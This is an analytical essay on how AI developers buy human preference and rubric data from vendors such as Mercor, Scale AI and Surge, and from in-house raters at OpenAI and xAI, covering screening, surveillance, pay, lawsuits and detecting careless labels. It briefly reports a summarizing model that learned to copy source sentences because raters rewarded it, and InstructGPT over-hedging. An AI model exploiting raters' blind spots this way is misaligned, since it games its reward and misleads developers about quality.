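Mercor also projects that startups and large companies will bring in more revenue than foundation model developers by 2028, according to 茄子, and its fundraising material already lists Citi as a customer. A bank knows its own work better than any AI developer does, but it probably has less practice at testing training data, which would make the vendor's own checks more important.

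### How Mercor runs a project

Applicants start with a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which reads their résumé and asks follow-up questions. According to Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors, some jobs also require a written exercise with rubrics. This is a better test of knowledge than uploading a diploma. But applicants can retake the interview up to three times, and if someone unqualified has a 20% chance of passing each time, three attempts raise it to 49%. The interview also can't test how carefully a person will work late at night under a deadline.

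Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this kind of work, many of them for Mercor. One of them, Katya (a pseudonym), had to pass a background check and install monitoring software before joining hundreds of others on a Slack channel. They wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, and each task took several hours. Other people then reviewed the results. Katya enjoyed the work, but Mercor paused the project two days later and canceled it within the week.

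The next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. A third project was like the first, but Katya also had to find prompts the model would fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, demands rose while time limits and pay fell. So many similar accounts are hard to dismiss, although unhappy raters may have been more willing to talk.

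Other vendors cancel work just as abruptly. A screenwriter whose essay Longreads excerpted was hired for and dismissed from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Developers' needs change quickly, so Mercor may get little warning itself.

The monitoring program, Insightful, tracks working time to the second. Mercor can deduct time that the program classifies as unproductive, and some raters who exceeded the target time for a task disappeared from the project the next day. One rater began turning the program off while reading instructions, and kept working unpaid after the target time.

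Unpaid work of this kind makes the time records inaccurate. If a rater stops the clock and keeps working, the recorded time is too short, and a developer who reasonably takes it as evidence of care may underestimate how much care went into the task. The vendor may also conclude that its target is realistic and tighten it further.

Target times can greatly affect the vendor's margin. One retail expert, whose job was to find prompts that models would fail, saw the target drop from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Suppose a developer pays $480 per task and the vendor pays the rater $40 an hour (both figures are invented). With an eight-hour target, the vendor pays the rater $320 and has a margin of 33%. With a target of three and a half hours, it pays $140 and has a margin of 71%. A rater who still needs five hours then earns $28 for each hour worked. Some reduction is fair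 because people get faster with practice, but this expert coped by turning off Insightful, asking ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for prompts they couldn't answer, and asking another chatbot to make the result sound more human.

Supervision could be poor too. Raters described managers in their early 20s who gave contradictory instructions. One rater who asked for guidance received a picture of a corgi with the caption "Use your judgment". On Nova, Mercor removed the help and support channels and the raters' ability to message one another. Like GlobalLogic's limits on questions, this leaves thousands of raters to interpret unclear instructions on their own, and their interpretations will differ.

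### Lawsuits and a security breach

Mercor treats its raters as independent contractors. Critics have called this a "scheme to misclassify workers", and Moneywise reports open cases. A company is not supposed to tell contractors when and how to work, so raters can argue that close monitoring and compulsory meetings make them employees. If courts agree, a vendor would have to loosen its control or pay the costs of employment, and those costs would reduce the margins that Mercor has projected. Looser control might put less pressure on raters to rush, but it might also mean less training and checking.

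In March 2026 Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, in which intruders reach a company through software or services it gets from others. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, writes that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. Several competing developers use Mercor, so one breach could in principle expose the secrets of all of them.

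Mercor kept growing without Meta, but it depends on a few buyers. In *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, Hornstein points to the danger of a big developer switching to a rival. As in the batch example, having so much to lose gives Mercor a reason to be careful, but only about faults its customers might catch. Meta could react to the breach because it found out about it, but a developer may never find out that raters rushed a batch.

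### From comparisons to rubrics

Much of Mercor's business has shifted from preference data to rubrics. According to Dzieza, training on people's ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test code by running it. Developers therefore began paying professionals to write rubrics that provide a similar check in other fields.

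A rubric gives points for each thing a good answer should do:

score = points for the criteria the answer meets / points for all the criteria

A person or another model goes through the criteria and marks each one as met or not. Take Google's lisinopril example, in which the neatly laid-out answer A omits the danger of combining the drug with ibuprofen and the plainer answer B mentions it. A doctor might write this rubric:

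| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct dose | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Warns about daily ibuprofen | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends seeing a doctor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is easy to read | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **5** | **9** |

B wins 90% to 50%. But if the person who wrote the rubric didn't know about the interaction, the second row would be missing, and A would win 100% to 80%.

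A rater's mistake in a rubric affects every answer the developer scores with it, which can be thousands for a single prompt. The same mistake in a comparison produces one wrong record, which other raters may outvote. So when a vendor sells rubrics instead of comparisons, it matters much more who wrote them and how much time they had.

The developer can also check more of what it buys, so part of what the economic models call the vendor's soft information has become hard. The developer can read the criteria, look up the dose and have two people apply the rubric to see whether they agree. It can also confirm that the reference answer gets full marks and that a deliberately bad answer doesn't.

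Rubrics are also cheaper to check, relative to their price, than comparisons. Checking a comparison independently means doing it again, which doubles the cost. A rubric that takes an expert four hours at $45 an hour costs $180 in pay, and a second expert could read it critically in half an hour for $22.50, an eighth as much.

A missing criterion is the hardest fault to find. Two graders who use the rubric without the ibuprofen row will agree perfectly, and the reference answer will get full marks if the rubric's author also wrote it. Only someone who knows about the interaction will notice the gap. A developer could have a second expert write a rubric for the same prompt without seeing the first, but it would have to pay the full price again.

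Prompts that a model is supposed to fail, which raters call stumpers, create another problem because the score comes from the rater's own rubric. The developer can confirm a low score by running the model again, but this doesn't show whether the rubric is reasonable. A rater who can't find a real weakness in three and a half hours could demand that an answer list exactly four risks when three or five would do just as well. The model then "fails", the rater meets the target, and the vendor can deliver the task. To catch this, a reviewer has to read the failed answers rather than just count them.

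Rubrics haven't replaced ordinary grading. In November 2026, Mercor was still recruiting generalists to write prompts and reference answers and to grade models' output, according to a recruiting email reprinted in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026). Katya's second project also involved judging whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used the right tone.

### What high pay can buy

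Mercor justifies its prices by arguing that few people can tell excellent work from good work. Foody discusses why the company pays poets $150 an hour in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. The argument is plausible, at least for rubrics, because hiring five cheaper raters won't help if only a physician would think of the ibuprofen warning.

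Mercor's original pricing also gave it a reason to recruit higher-paid raters. In 2025 it charged customers an hourly finder's fee and matching rate, according to TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*. If such a fee is a percentage of pay, the vendor earns more from a surgeon than from a student, even when the task doesn't need a surgeon.

There is some evidence that customers value the results. Researchers at Meta reportedly preferred Mercor's data, and developers that can run their own tests have kept increasing their orders. But this evidence doesn't separate the effect of pay from the effects of Mercor's interviews, speed or switch to rubrics. Raters who joined early in Mercor's expansion recall better pay than elsewhere and supervisors who could answer questions. Nobody has published a comparison of their work with what Mercor delivered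 after conditions worsened. A proper test of the effect of pay would give similar experts the same tasks at different rates.

High pay should also make raters more careful because they have more to lose. Suppose a rater earns $90 an hour for 15 hours a week and could earn $40 an hour elsewhere. If the project has ten weeks left, dismissal costs the rater $7,500. If skipping the careful part of a task saves $50 worth of effort, the vendor needs to catch only one careless task in 150 to make skipping it unprofitable. But a rater who expects the project to end after one more week has only $750 at stake, so the vendor has to catch one in 15. A rater who earns $20 an hour and could earn $15 elsewhere would also have $750 at stake if the same weekly hours were sure to last ten weeks.

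## Meta as customer and part-owner of vendors

A large order gives a vendor something to lose, just as high pay does for a rater, but this improves the data only if the customer can tell good work from bad and is willing to switch vendors. Meta has published unusual detail about how it bought preference data, and in 2025 it acquired almost half of one of its vendors.

### How Meta bought comparisons for Llama 2

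*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes how Meta trained the chat models it released that year. The models are long obsolete, but the paper is still one of the fullest accounts of a large purchase of preference data.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, about 45 times as many, because more raters joined and the existing ones worked faster with practice. For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure".

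Meta took part in choosing its vendors' raters. Candidates took four tests of their writing and judgment, and Meta's staff marked some of the written answers. In one test, candidates graded and ranked answers that Meta's team had already judged, and they had to agree with the team on at least 27 of 31 questions. This test measures whether candidates can judge the way Meta wants, but not how carefully they will work once hired.

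Before Meta used the raters' work, content managers also checked that it fitted the earlier conversation, followed the prompt's instructions, contained no language errors and broke no safety rules. These checks are sensible for written answers, but they wouldn't expose a rater who picked one of two answers without reading them. The paper doesn't say whether the content managers worked for Meta or for a vendor.

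### Markedly different results from different vendors

Touvron and colleagues also say that different annotation platforms and vendors can lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". They conclude that a developer should check its data even when it buys it from vendors.

The remark is good evidence that Meta used several vendors and saw differences between them large enough to mention. But it comes from the part of the paper about answers that people wrote for the model to imitate, not the part about comparisons. The model copies written answers directly, so a vendor's careless or long-winded writers will probably affect it quickly. A comparison only slightly changes a reward model's scores, and the same carelessness might be harder to notice there.

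The paper doesn't name the vendors, give figures, describe any test or report whether Meta dropped the worse vendors. The differences may not all have been the vendors' fault, since one vendor may have had harder prompts, different instructions or less time than another.

In the only check with a published size, Meta's researchers examined 180 examples and found that the model's own answers were often as good as those people had written. This persuaded them to put more of their effort into having people compare answers. The check compared people with the model, not one vendor with another. Even if the examples had come equally from three vendors, with about 10% of them faulty, the margin of error on each vendor's fault rate would have been nearly eight percentage points, small enough to spot a disastrous vendor but too large to rank three ordinary ones.

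### How a customer can compare vendors

To compare two vendors fairly, a developer can send both the same pairs of answers and check their verdicts against those of its own staff. This example assumes, as before, that careful people agree with each other on 70% of comparisons and that careless verdicts are random. If one vendor's raters are careful 90% of the time and the other's 70%, they will match the staff on 68% and 64% of pairs. The developer needs about 2,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

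At $10 a comparison, the two vendors would charge $44,000 in total. The developer's staff would need about 370 hours at ten minutes a pair. That is a modest cost for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on labels.

A vendor that knows it is being evaluated can assign its best raters, then switch to ordinary ones after it wins the contract. The developer can reduce this problem by mixing shared pairs into regular work throughout the contract.

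Using several vendors also makes it easier to leave a bad one, because the others already know the instructions and have trained raters. But each vendor then has a smaller order to lose. Contracts that a customer can end quickly make the threat of leaving credible, but a vendor that may lose the customer next month has little reason to spend money on training raters for it.

### Why a bad batch is hard to trace

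Developers usually mix data from many sources before training. Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, some of it public. If a model trained on such a mixture performs poorly, its overall score doesn't show which supplier's data was at fault.

A developer that records the vendor for every label can hold back some comparisons from each vendor and check how often the reward model's scores match them. Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing but published no results by vendor.

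Even then, careful raters can look careless when the work is difficult. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with raters much more often when the raters had a strong preference. The table combines Meta's agreement figures with an invented mix of verdicts for two equally careful vendors.

| Rater's verdict | Reward model agrees | Share at vendor A | Share at vendor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 25% | 10% |
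| Better | 67.5% | 25% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 30% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 25% | 40% |
| **Overall agreement** | | **66%** | **62%** |

Vendor B looks worse only because it received closer pairs. If its raters had received the same pairs as A's and guessed on a fifth of them, agreement would have been about 63%, so the closer pairs lower B's score slightly more than that guessing would have. The developer can separate the effect of closer pairs from that of guessing by assigning pairs to vendors at random, but that conflicts with sending medical questions to the vendor that has doctors.

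The same ambiguity affects Meta's own data. The share of near-ties rose sharply from batch to batch. Touvron and colleagues explain that the model had improved, so raters more often had to choose between two good answers. This is probably the main reason, but Meta was also adding raters quickly, and people who are new, tired or in a hurry may also mark more pairs as "unsure".

Training without one vendor's data is a more direct test, but it is also flawed because Meta's reward models were still improving with more data when collection ended. Removing any reasonably good batch might therefore have lowered their accuracy. A fair test would replace the missing data with the same amount from another vendor. It would also require training a separate reward model for each vendor, and perhaps a chat model as well.

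Results from trained models also come late. The last three batches in Meta's schedule contained 45% of all comparisons. If a vendor's work had got worse at the start of batch 12 and the effect had taken three weeks to appear in a trained model, Meta would already have bought all the affected data.

When nobody can trace a fault to the vendor responsible, careful vendors are punished too. Suppose four vendors split an order equally and one saves $3 million through careless work. The developer is disappointed with the model and cuts its orders from all four, which costs them $8 million in profit in total. The careless vendor loses $2 million of that, so it is still $1 million ahead. If the developer had traced the fault and taken the whole $8 million from that vendor, the vendor would have lost more than it saved.

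Secrecy limits the damage to a bad vendor's reputation. Meta warned other developers in its paper that vendors differ, but did not say which ones to avoid. A developer has good reasons to keep quiet, because naming a vendor could start a legal dispute and knowing the best one is an advantage over competitors. Researchers who change jobs presumably take some of this knowledge with them, but each customer still has to repeat much of the testing, and a vendor that has served one customer badly can still sell to another.

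### Meta buys 49% of Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta, already an investor in Scale AI, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company (Fortune, 2025). Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Several of Scale's other large customers, which compete with Meta, began to leave within days.

Google was Scale AI's largest customer. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a reprinted Reuters report, says that Google spent about $150 million on Scale's services in 2024, about 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue. Google had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, but after the Meta deal it wanted to move all its key contracts and was already talking to Scale's competitors. Microsoft was also pulling back, and Elon Musk's xAI was looking to leave.

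According to Reuters' sources, they mainly feared that Meta would learn their research priorities and plans. Customers often show a labeling company proprietary data and prototype products. Even an ordinary set of instructions reveals which weaknesses a developer is trying to fix. Scale said its business remained strong and it was committed to protecting customers' data, but it wouldn't discuss Google.

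Scale has since made a similar argument about the sensitivity of training data. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), a post on Scale's blog, explains why the company doesn't sell data to Chinese labs. Fenkell writes that such data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it" and shows where US capabilities are heading. If that is true, Meta could also learn a good deal from its competitors' orders.

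These departures show that big customers can leave a vendor quickly, but they are weak evidence that customers punish vendors for bad labels. Google's earlier behavior is also hard to interpret. The leaked Bulba documents describe spam in Scale's work for Google until April 2024, yet Google planned to spend a third more with Scale in 2025 than in 2024. It had also been looking for additional vendors for more than a year. Google may not have known about the spam, may have thought it minor, or may have been cutting Scale's share of a growing budget.

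OpenAI is a better example of a customer leaving over the product. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reports that OpenAI's finance chief signaled right after the deal that the company would keep working with Scale. Days later a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out, but said this had begun before Meta's purchase because OpenAI needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Reuters' sources also dated the decision to several months earlier, which makes the explanation more credible. OpenAI had increasingly turned to other suppliers, including Mercor.

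The chief executive of Handshake, a competitor of Scale, told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", and the head of Labelbox, another competitor, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue. Such statements are partly advertising. But if demand did triple, these vendors had to recruit and train raters very quickly, and hurried recruitment was one of the problems in the Bulba program. When customers all leave one vendor at once, the quality of the other vendors' work may therefore fall, at least for a while.

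### When one customer owns part of the vendor

Rivals also feared second-class treatment if Scale put Meta's needs first, according to the investor Ashu Garg in *Meta’s bet on Scale & the new AI data paradigm*. Good raters in narrow fields are scarce, so a vendor with 20 suitable cardiologists has to decide which customer gets them.

Meta's incentives differ from those of Scale's other owners. If neglecting a project for one of Meta's rivals costs Scale $10 million in profit, Meta's share of the loss is $4.9 million. Meta still gains overall if the delay to its rival is worth more than that, while the other owners lose $5.1 million and gain nothing.

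Meta can't simply order Scale to neglect a rival's work or pass on the rival's secrets, because Meta's stake carries no votes, R&D World reports. But Wang was still chairman of Scale's board in July 2026, more than a year after moving to Meta (Scale AI, 2026). There is no public evidence that Scale has done either of these things. But a customer would have trouble detecting them, so it makes sense to leave without waiting for proof.

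Part-ownership could also make Meta a less demanding customer. If Meta moved an order from Scale to Surge AI at the same price, and Scale would have made $30 million in profit on it, Meta would lose $14.7 million through its 49% stake. Switching would be worthwhile only if Surge's data were worth at least that much more to Meta. However, the researchers who choose the data may not care about that loss, and Meta spends so much on AI that nobody else there may care either.

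Ownership could also have benefits. An owner might get access to records on individual raters that a vendor withholds from ordinary customers. It could then catch problems before training instead of inferring them from a model's poor performance. Whether Meta's deal included such access is not public.

### Meta's researchers and Surge

Within about two months of the deal, Meta's researchers were reportedly unhappy with Scale's data. *Meta $14.3B Scale AI Investment Faces Leadership Departures, Data Quality Concerns*, a news summary, says they increasingly relied on Surge and Mercor, whose raters had more specialized knowledge. It attributes the problem to Scale's original approach of using large crowds of low-paid workers. A Meta spokesperson denied there were quality problems.

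The denial is weak evidence, because Meta had just spent $14.3 billion on the company. The researchers' reported preference is more informative, since their employer had a strong reason to want Scale's data to be good. It also fits OpenAI's complaint about expertise. But neither side published a test, and large developers normally buy from several vendors. Thousands of people tagged Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor, but that was routine work and is not evidence about Scale's experts.

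Scale had already been recruiting more raters with advanced degrees, as Metz notes. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, responded to doubts about the company by saying it was still growing and was moving beyond labeling into AI applications, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). His response may reassure investors, but it doesn't address a researcher's concerns about label quality.

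Surge had probably overtaken Scale in revenue before Meta bought its stake in Scale. Surge's 2024 revenue was an estimated $1.2 billion, compared with the $870 million Reuters reported for Scale. Sacra's *Surge gains from independence and quality* attributes Surge's gains to its independent ownership, closely managed expert work, trust ratings and systems for redoing faulty work, and argues that these systems make quality easier to audit.

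That would be a real advantage if customers can inspect the ratings and rework records themselves, but if they see only a summary, they still depend on Surge's account of its own work. Sacra also treats customers' moves from Scale to Surge as a sign of concern about both trust and quality. The two concerns are nearly impossible to separate for moves after June 2025, because a developer that disliked Scale's labels and one that feared Meta would both have switched.

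### Scale and Meta in late 2026

Scale survived the loss of business, but with a smaller workforce and a growing applications business. It cut about 14% of its workforce roughly a month after the deal, and by mid-2026 it had about 1,300 full-time employees, according to Faisal (2026), *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*. In August, Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, took over as chief executive. Scale said the change came as customer numbers were growing in both its data and applications businesses. The Next Web reported that applications were on track to overtake data within 18 months.

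In December 2026 Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that serves leading AI developers. A spokesperson said the company was still investing in that business and restructuring the team to suit customers' changing needs. Faisal names OpenAI and Google among the developers the team works with. If that is current, Scale kept or regained at least some of their business, but the description may refer to older relationships.

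Scale is aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue in 2026, at least 15% above 2024. Mercor has grown far faster. Scale has clearly lost ground in a fast-growing market, and its ownership, its labels and its move into applications may all have contributed. If labeling becomes a smaller part of Scale's revenue, the threat of losing a labeling customer will matter less to it.

It has become harder to follow how Meta sources its training data since it suspended its work with Mercor. In June, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) described open revolt in a 6,500-person unit where Meta had drafted elite engineers to label data. Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious". The same month, after privacy objections, Meta paused a program that collected data from its staff for AI training (IBTimes UK, *'Watching Really Smart People'*, 2026).

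It is not publicly known how many of those engineers label data or how much Meta still buys from Scale and Surge. Using its own staff gives Meta direct access to the people who make the labels and keeps its plans from outside vendors. The work may still be careless, because engineers who resent the assignment can rush through comparisons just as contractors can.

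## OpenAI and xAI: developers that chose or employed raters themselves

OpenAI and xAI looked for people specifically to label data and dealt with them directly, whereas Meta told engineers hired for other work to do it. In its early work on human feedback, OpenAI used vendors mainly to find raters, then tested and trained those raters itself. Elon Musk's company xAI employs "tutors" to train its chatbot Grok, although some have come through outside agencies.

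### What OpenAI changed after 2019

OpenAI had little contact with the raters in its first experiments with preference data for language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers sent Scale AI a text with four possible continuations or summaries, and Scale returned the number of the one its rater chose. The researchers explained the task to Scale with written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves.

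The summarizing model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred its summaries even to human-written ones, perhaps because some raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. They were not necessarily careless, since they were instructed to penalize inaccuracy but not copying.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that the researchers had thought the earlier summaries fairly poor. OpenAI now sent raters comparisons in large batches instead of continuously during training. It also gave them detailed instructions and regular feedback, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking how often they agreed with the researchers.

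*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) discusses the agreement figures from both projects, but the raw percentages aren't comparable. Raters chose among four options in 2019 and between two in 2020, so guessing would produce 25% agreement in 2019 and 50% in 2020. The figures below are adjusted, as in Cohen's kappa, so that chance agreement equals zero: (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

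| Task | Researchers with each other | Raters with researchers | Researchers, adjusted | Raters, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations, 2019 | about 60% | 38% | 47% | 17% |
| Summaries, 2019 | about 60% | 46% | 47% | 28% |
| Summaries, 2020 | 73% | 77% | 46% | 54% |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally in both years, while the raters' agreement rose to about the same level. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that it rose higher. Scale was still one of OpenAI's three sources of raters in 2020, alongside the freelance platform Upwork and another labeling firm, Lionbridge, so OpenAI got better agreement without dropping the vendor. Closer contact probably helped, though OpenAI had also changed its models and how it collected data.

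### Forty raters for InstructGPT

InstructGPT was a forerunner of ChatGPT. To train it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI screened the candidates in four ways:

- They flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or political passages, and OpenAI compared their labels with its researchers' labels.
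- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI again measured agreement with its researchers.
- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two tests and a grade of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively. Like the tests Meta later used for Llama 2, this screening measured how well candidates agreed with the developer, not how carefully they would work later.

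OpenAI wrote the instructions, revised them when they proved confusing, and again answered questions in a chat room. It kept the team small to make this contact easier. It generally told raters to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, whereas Google later told GlobalLogic's raters not to skip them.

The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a "held-out" group from the same suppliers, without screening them or training on their labels. These raters agreed 77.3% of the time, a difference larger than the margins of error, so the figures don't show that screening made raters more consistent with each other. The two groups may have judged different items, or the screening may have favored people who notice problems that others miss. Raters can also agree often because they use the same shortcut.

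The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened ones did. OpenAI also split its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The small drop suggests that the models learned more than the quirks of individual raters, but it doesn't show that they could predict the preferences of people outside this small pool.

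A developer that works closely with raters can also pass its mistakes on to the model. OpenAI told raters to reward answers that expressed uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, it replied that there was no way to accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

OpenAI also had little protection against one rater's mistakes because, to save money, it had only one person label most comparisons. Each rater ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and OpenAI converted the ranking into a comparison for every pair of answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons, so one careless ranking could add many wrong ones.

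### xAI's tutors

In 2024 xAI advertised remote, full-time tutoring jobs on six-month contracts at $35 to $65 an hour, according to Business Insider. Tutors label text, speech and video, and finance tutors may have to record themselves, according to xAI's listing for that role. The duties in xAI's *Business Expert*, a listing for customer support specialists, include solving realistic business problems and criticizing the model's answers.

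The team added about 700 people between February and September 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). By September it had about 1,500 members, more than half of xAI's workforce.

Employing tutors directly didn't let xAI see how carefully they worked. In July 2025 it ordered them to install the monitoring program Hubstaff, even on personal computers. Some Outlier raters also use Hubstaff. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company’s Employees Under Surveillance* reports that xAI later relaxed the deadline. According to ITC.ua, xAI also offered tutors $50 a month toward a separate device, or let them set up a separate account on their own computer. One worker resigned publicly, calling the requirement "surveillance disguised as productivity".

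In September, xAI gave tutors less than 24 hours to take tests that would decide their future roles. Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* describes tests on science, coding and safety, and one called "Shitposters and Doomscrollers". For that test, xAI asked tutors to rank posts on Musk's social network X from "Weak" to "Banger" and to send a screenshot of their own X activity. Two tutors stayed up all night, and another ran out of time.

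On September 12, the day the tests were due, xAI began laying off at least 500 people, mostly generalists who had moved between projects. Three days later the team's new head, Diego Pasini, told the remaining staff that the cuts were over, but more than 100 of them lost their jobs within hours. Many of these appeared to be international workers on contracts with outside agencies, so xAI had never employed all its raters directly.

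Pasini also promised a 10% raise and a team ten times as large. The new jobs were for specialists in fields such as medicine and finance, and were advertised at $45 to $100 an hour. The same shift toward expertise was helping Mercor and Surge win customers.

xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026, Fortune (2026) reports. It spent the first months of the year recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians, then paused, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, adds that the human resources department could not keep up with the applicants, whom a vendor would otherwise have screened, and that the pause was not expected to be permanent.

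The pause may not have covered every role. Days later, *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026) reported that xAI was looking for Chinese-language tutors. That same week, SpaceX engineer Jack Garabedian replaced Pasini. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) quotes an internal note referring to "hundreds of experts" on the team, so the promised tenfold growth had probably not happened.

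In August, Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would be trained on internal company data, including their work, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). This gives xAI training material from people whose main job isn't labeling, though it doesn't replace a tutor's comparison of two answers.

### What changes when the vendor's role shrinks

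| | Typical vendor project | InstructGPT | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the guidelines | Developer, vendor or both | OpenAI's researchers | xAI |
| Who answers raters' questions | Mostly the vendor | OpenAI's researchers | Onboarding staff, managers and technical staff |
| Who holds individual records | Vendor | OpenAI | xAI |
| Who gains when work passes a check | Vendor and rater | Mainly the rater | Tutor and probably the tutor's manager |

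The last row matters most in Tirole's model. xAI sets its tutors' pay, so no vendor, except perhaps the agencies, can cancel its incentives with a subcontract. If tutors hurry, xAI saves on wages but gets worse labels, so it has a reason to weigh the savings against the quality. Because it already employs the tutors, it can also train them without worrying that this will make it their joint employer.

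Still, a large in-house program needs supervisors. xAI's listing for an *Onboarding & Training Specialist* says the specialist is the main contact for new tutors, tracks their early performance and works with quality and program leads. A manager whose reputation depends on the tutors' performance has some reason to overlook poor work, much like the foreman in Tirole's examples. Unlike a vendor, though, a manager can't keep the wages saved by rushing the work.

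Whether researchers can answer raters' questions themselves depends largely on how many raters there are. If each rater asks one question a week and an answer takes five minutes, answering a team of 40 takes about 40 minutes per working day. Answering 10,000 raters would take 21 people working full-time. OpenAI's later projects, some of which had more than 10,000 contractors, could hardly have been run like InstructGPT. Even in the InstructGPT period, OpenAI bought other labels from Sama in Kenya under a much less direct arrangement.

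### What stays the same

A developer that holds the individual records can catch a rater who guesses all the time, but one who guesses occasionally is harder to catch. For *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions with web searches, OpenAI paid 56 contractors from Upwork and Surge AI by the hour, so they did not earn more by finishing more tasks. To check the raters' work, OpenAI's researchers also completed about 100 comparisons that every rater had to do, and agreed with the raters 74% of the time.

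Over 100 comparisons, a careful rater with a true agreement rate of 74% will usually score between 65% and 83%. A rater who guesses on everything will score about 50% and stand out, but one who guesses on a fifth of the tasks will average 69%, well within the careful rater's range. Comparisons took about ten minutes each, so the test took each rater nearly 17 hours, and a more precise one would have taken much longer.

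The evidence of time pressure at xAI is weaker than the evidence about GlobalLogic because it comes from the September tests, not from ordinary tasks. Fear of dismissal was probably at least as strong at xAI as at GlobalLogic. A full-time contract gives tutors more to lose, but that matters less if they expect to lose the job however well they work. Tutors who expect this also have less reason to tell a manager that a guideline makes no sense.

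Direct contact does not make raters more representative of the people who use the model either. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%). Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the model on the preferences of these raters and of the researchers who instructed them. Five people supplied about half of the data for WebGPT. xAI's test on posts may also have narrowed its group of tutors by favoring those who shared the humor of X's heavy users.

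### In-house and vendor labels on the same items

The closest thing to a direct comparison is OpenAI's 2019 check, in which its researchers and Scale's raters judged the same items. The researchers agreed with each other much more than with the raters. But the researchers had designed the task, so they would probably have agreed less with any newcomer, including a new employee, than with each other.

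*Observations on Tesla’s AI Day* (CleanTechnica, 2021) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work, described labels from an outside supplier as slow to arrive and low in quality. It also reports that Tesla moved the work in-house and built a team of 1,000. However, Karpathy was defending a decision Tesla had already made, and the work involved marking objects in driving footage rather than judging preferences.

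Comparing InstructGPT or xAI with GlobalLogic or Mercor can't settle the question either. InstructGPT's raters ranked the answers of a much weaker model, xAI's tutors do many kinds of work, and pay differs widely between the programs. xAI doesn't appear to have published any agreement rates, and Grok's performance depends on too many other things to be a measure of how good its tutors are.

A developer could compare employed raters with vendor raters much as it would compare two vendors, by giving both groups the same pairs, time and pay, but a neutral third group should judge the results. xAI was well placed to run such a test before September 2025, because its team then apparently included both employees and people on agency contracts.

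## What rushed, guessed and filtered labels do to a reward model

Raters' judgments reach the main model mostly through the scores of a reward model trained on them, no matter who employs the raters. We can use the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate how rushing, filtering and shortcuts affect those scores.

### From preferences to score gaps

Turned around, the formula gives the gap between two answers' scores that fits a known preference:

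r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

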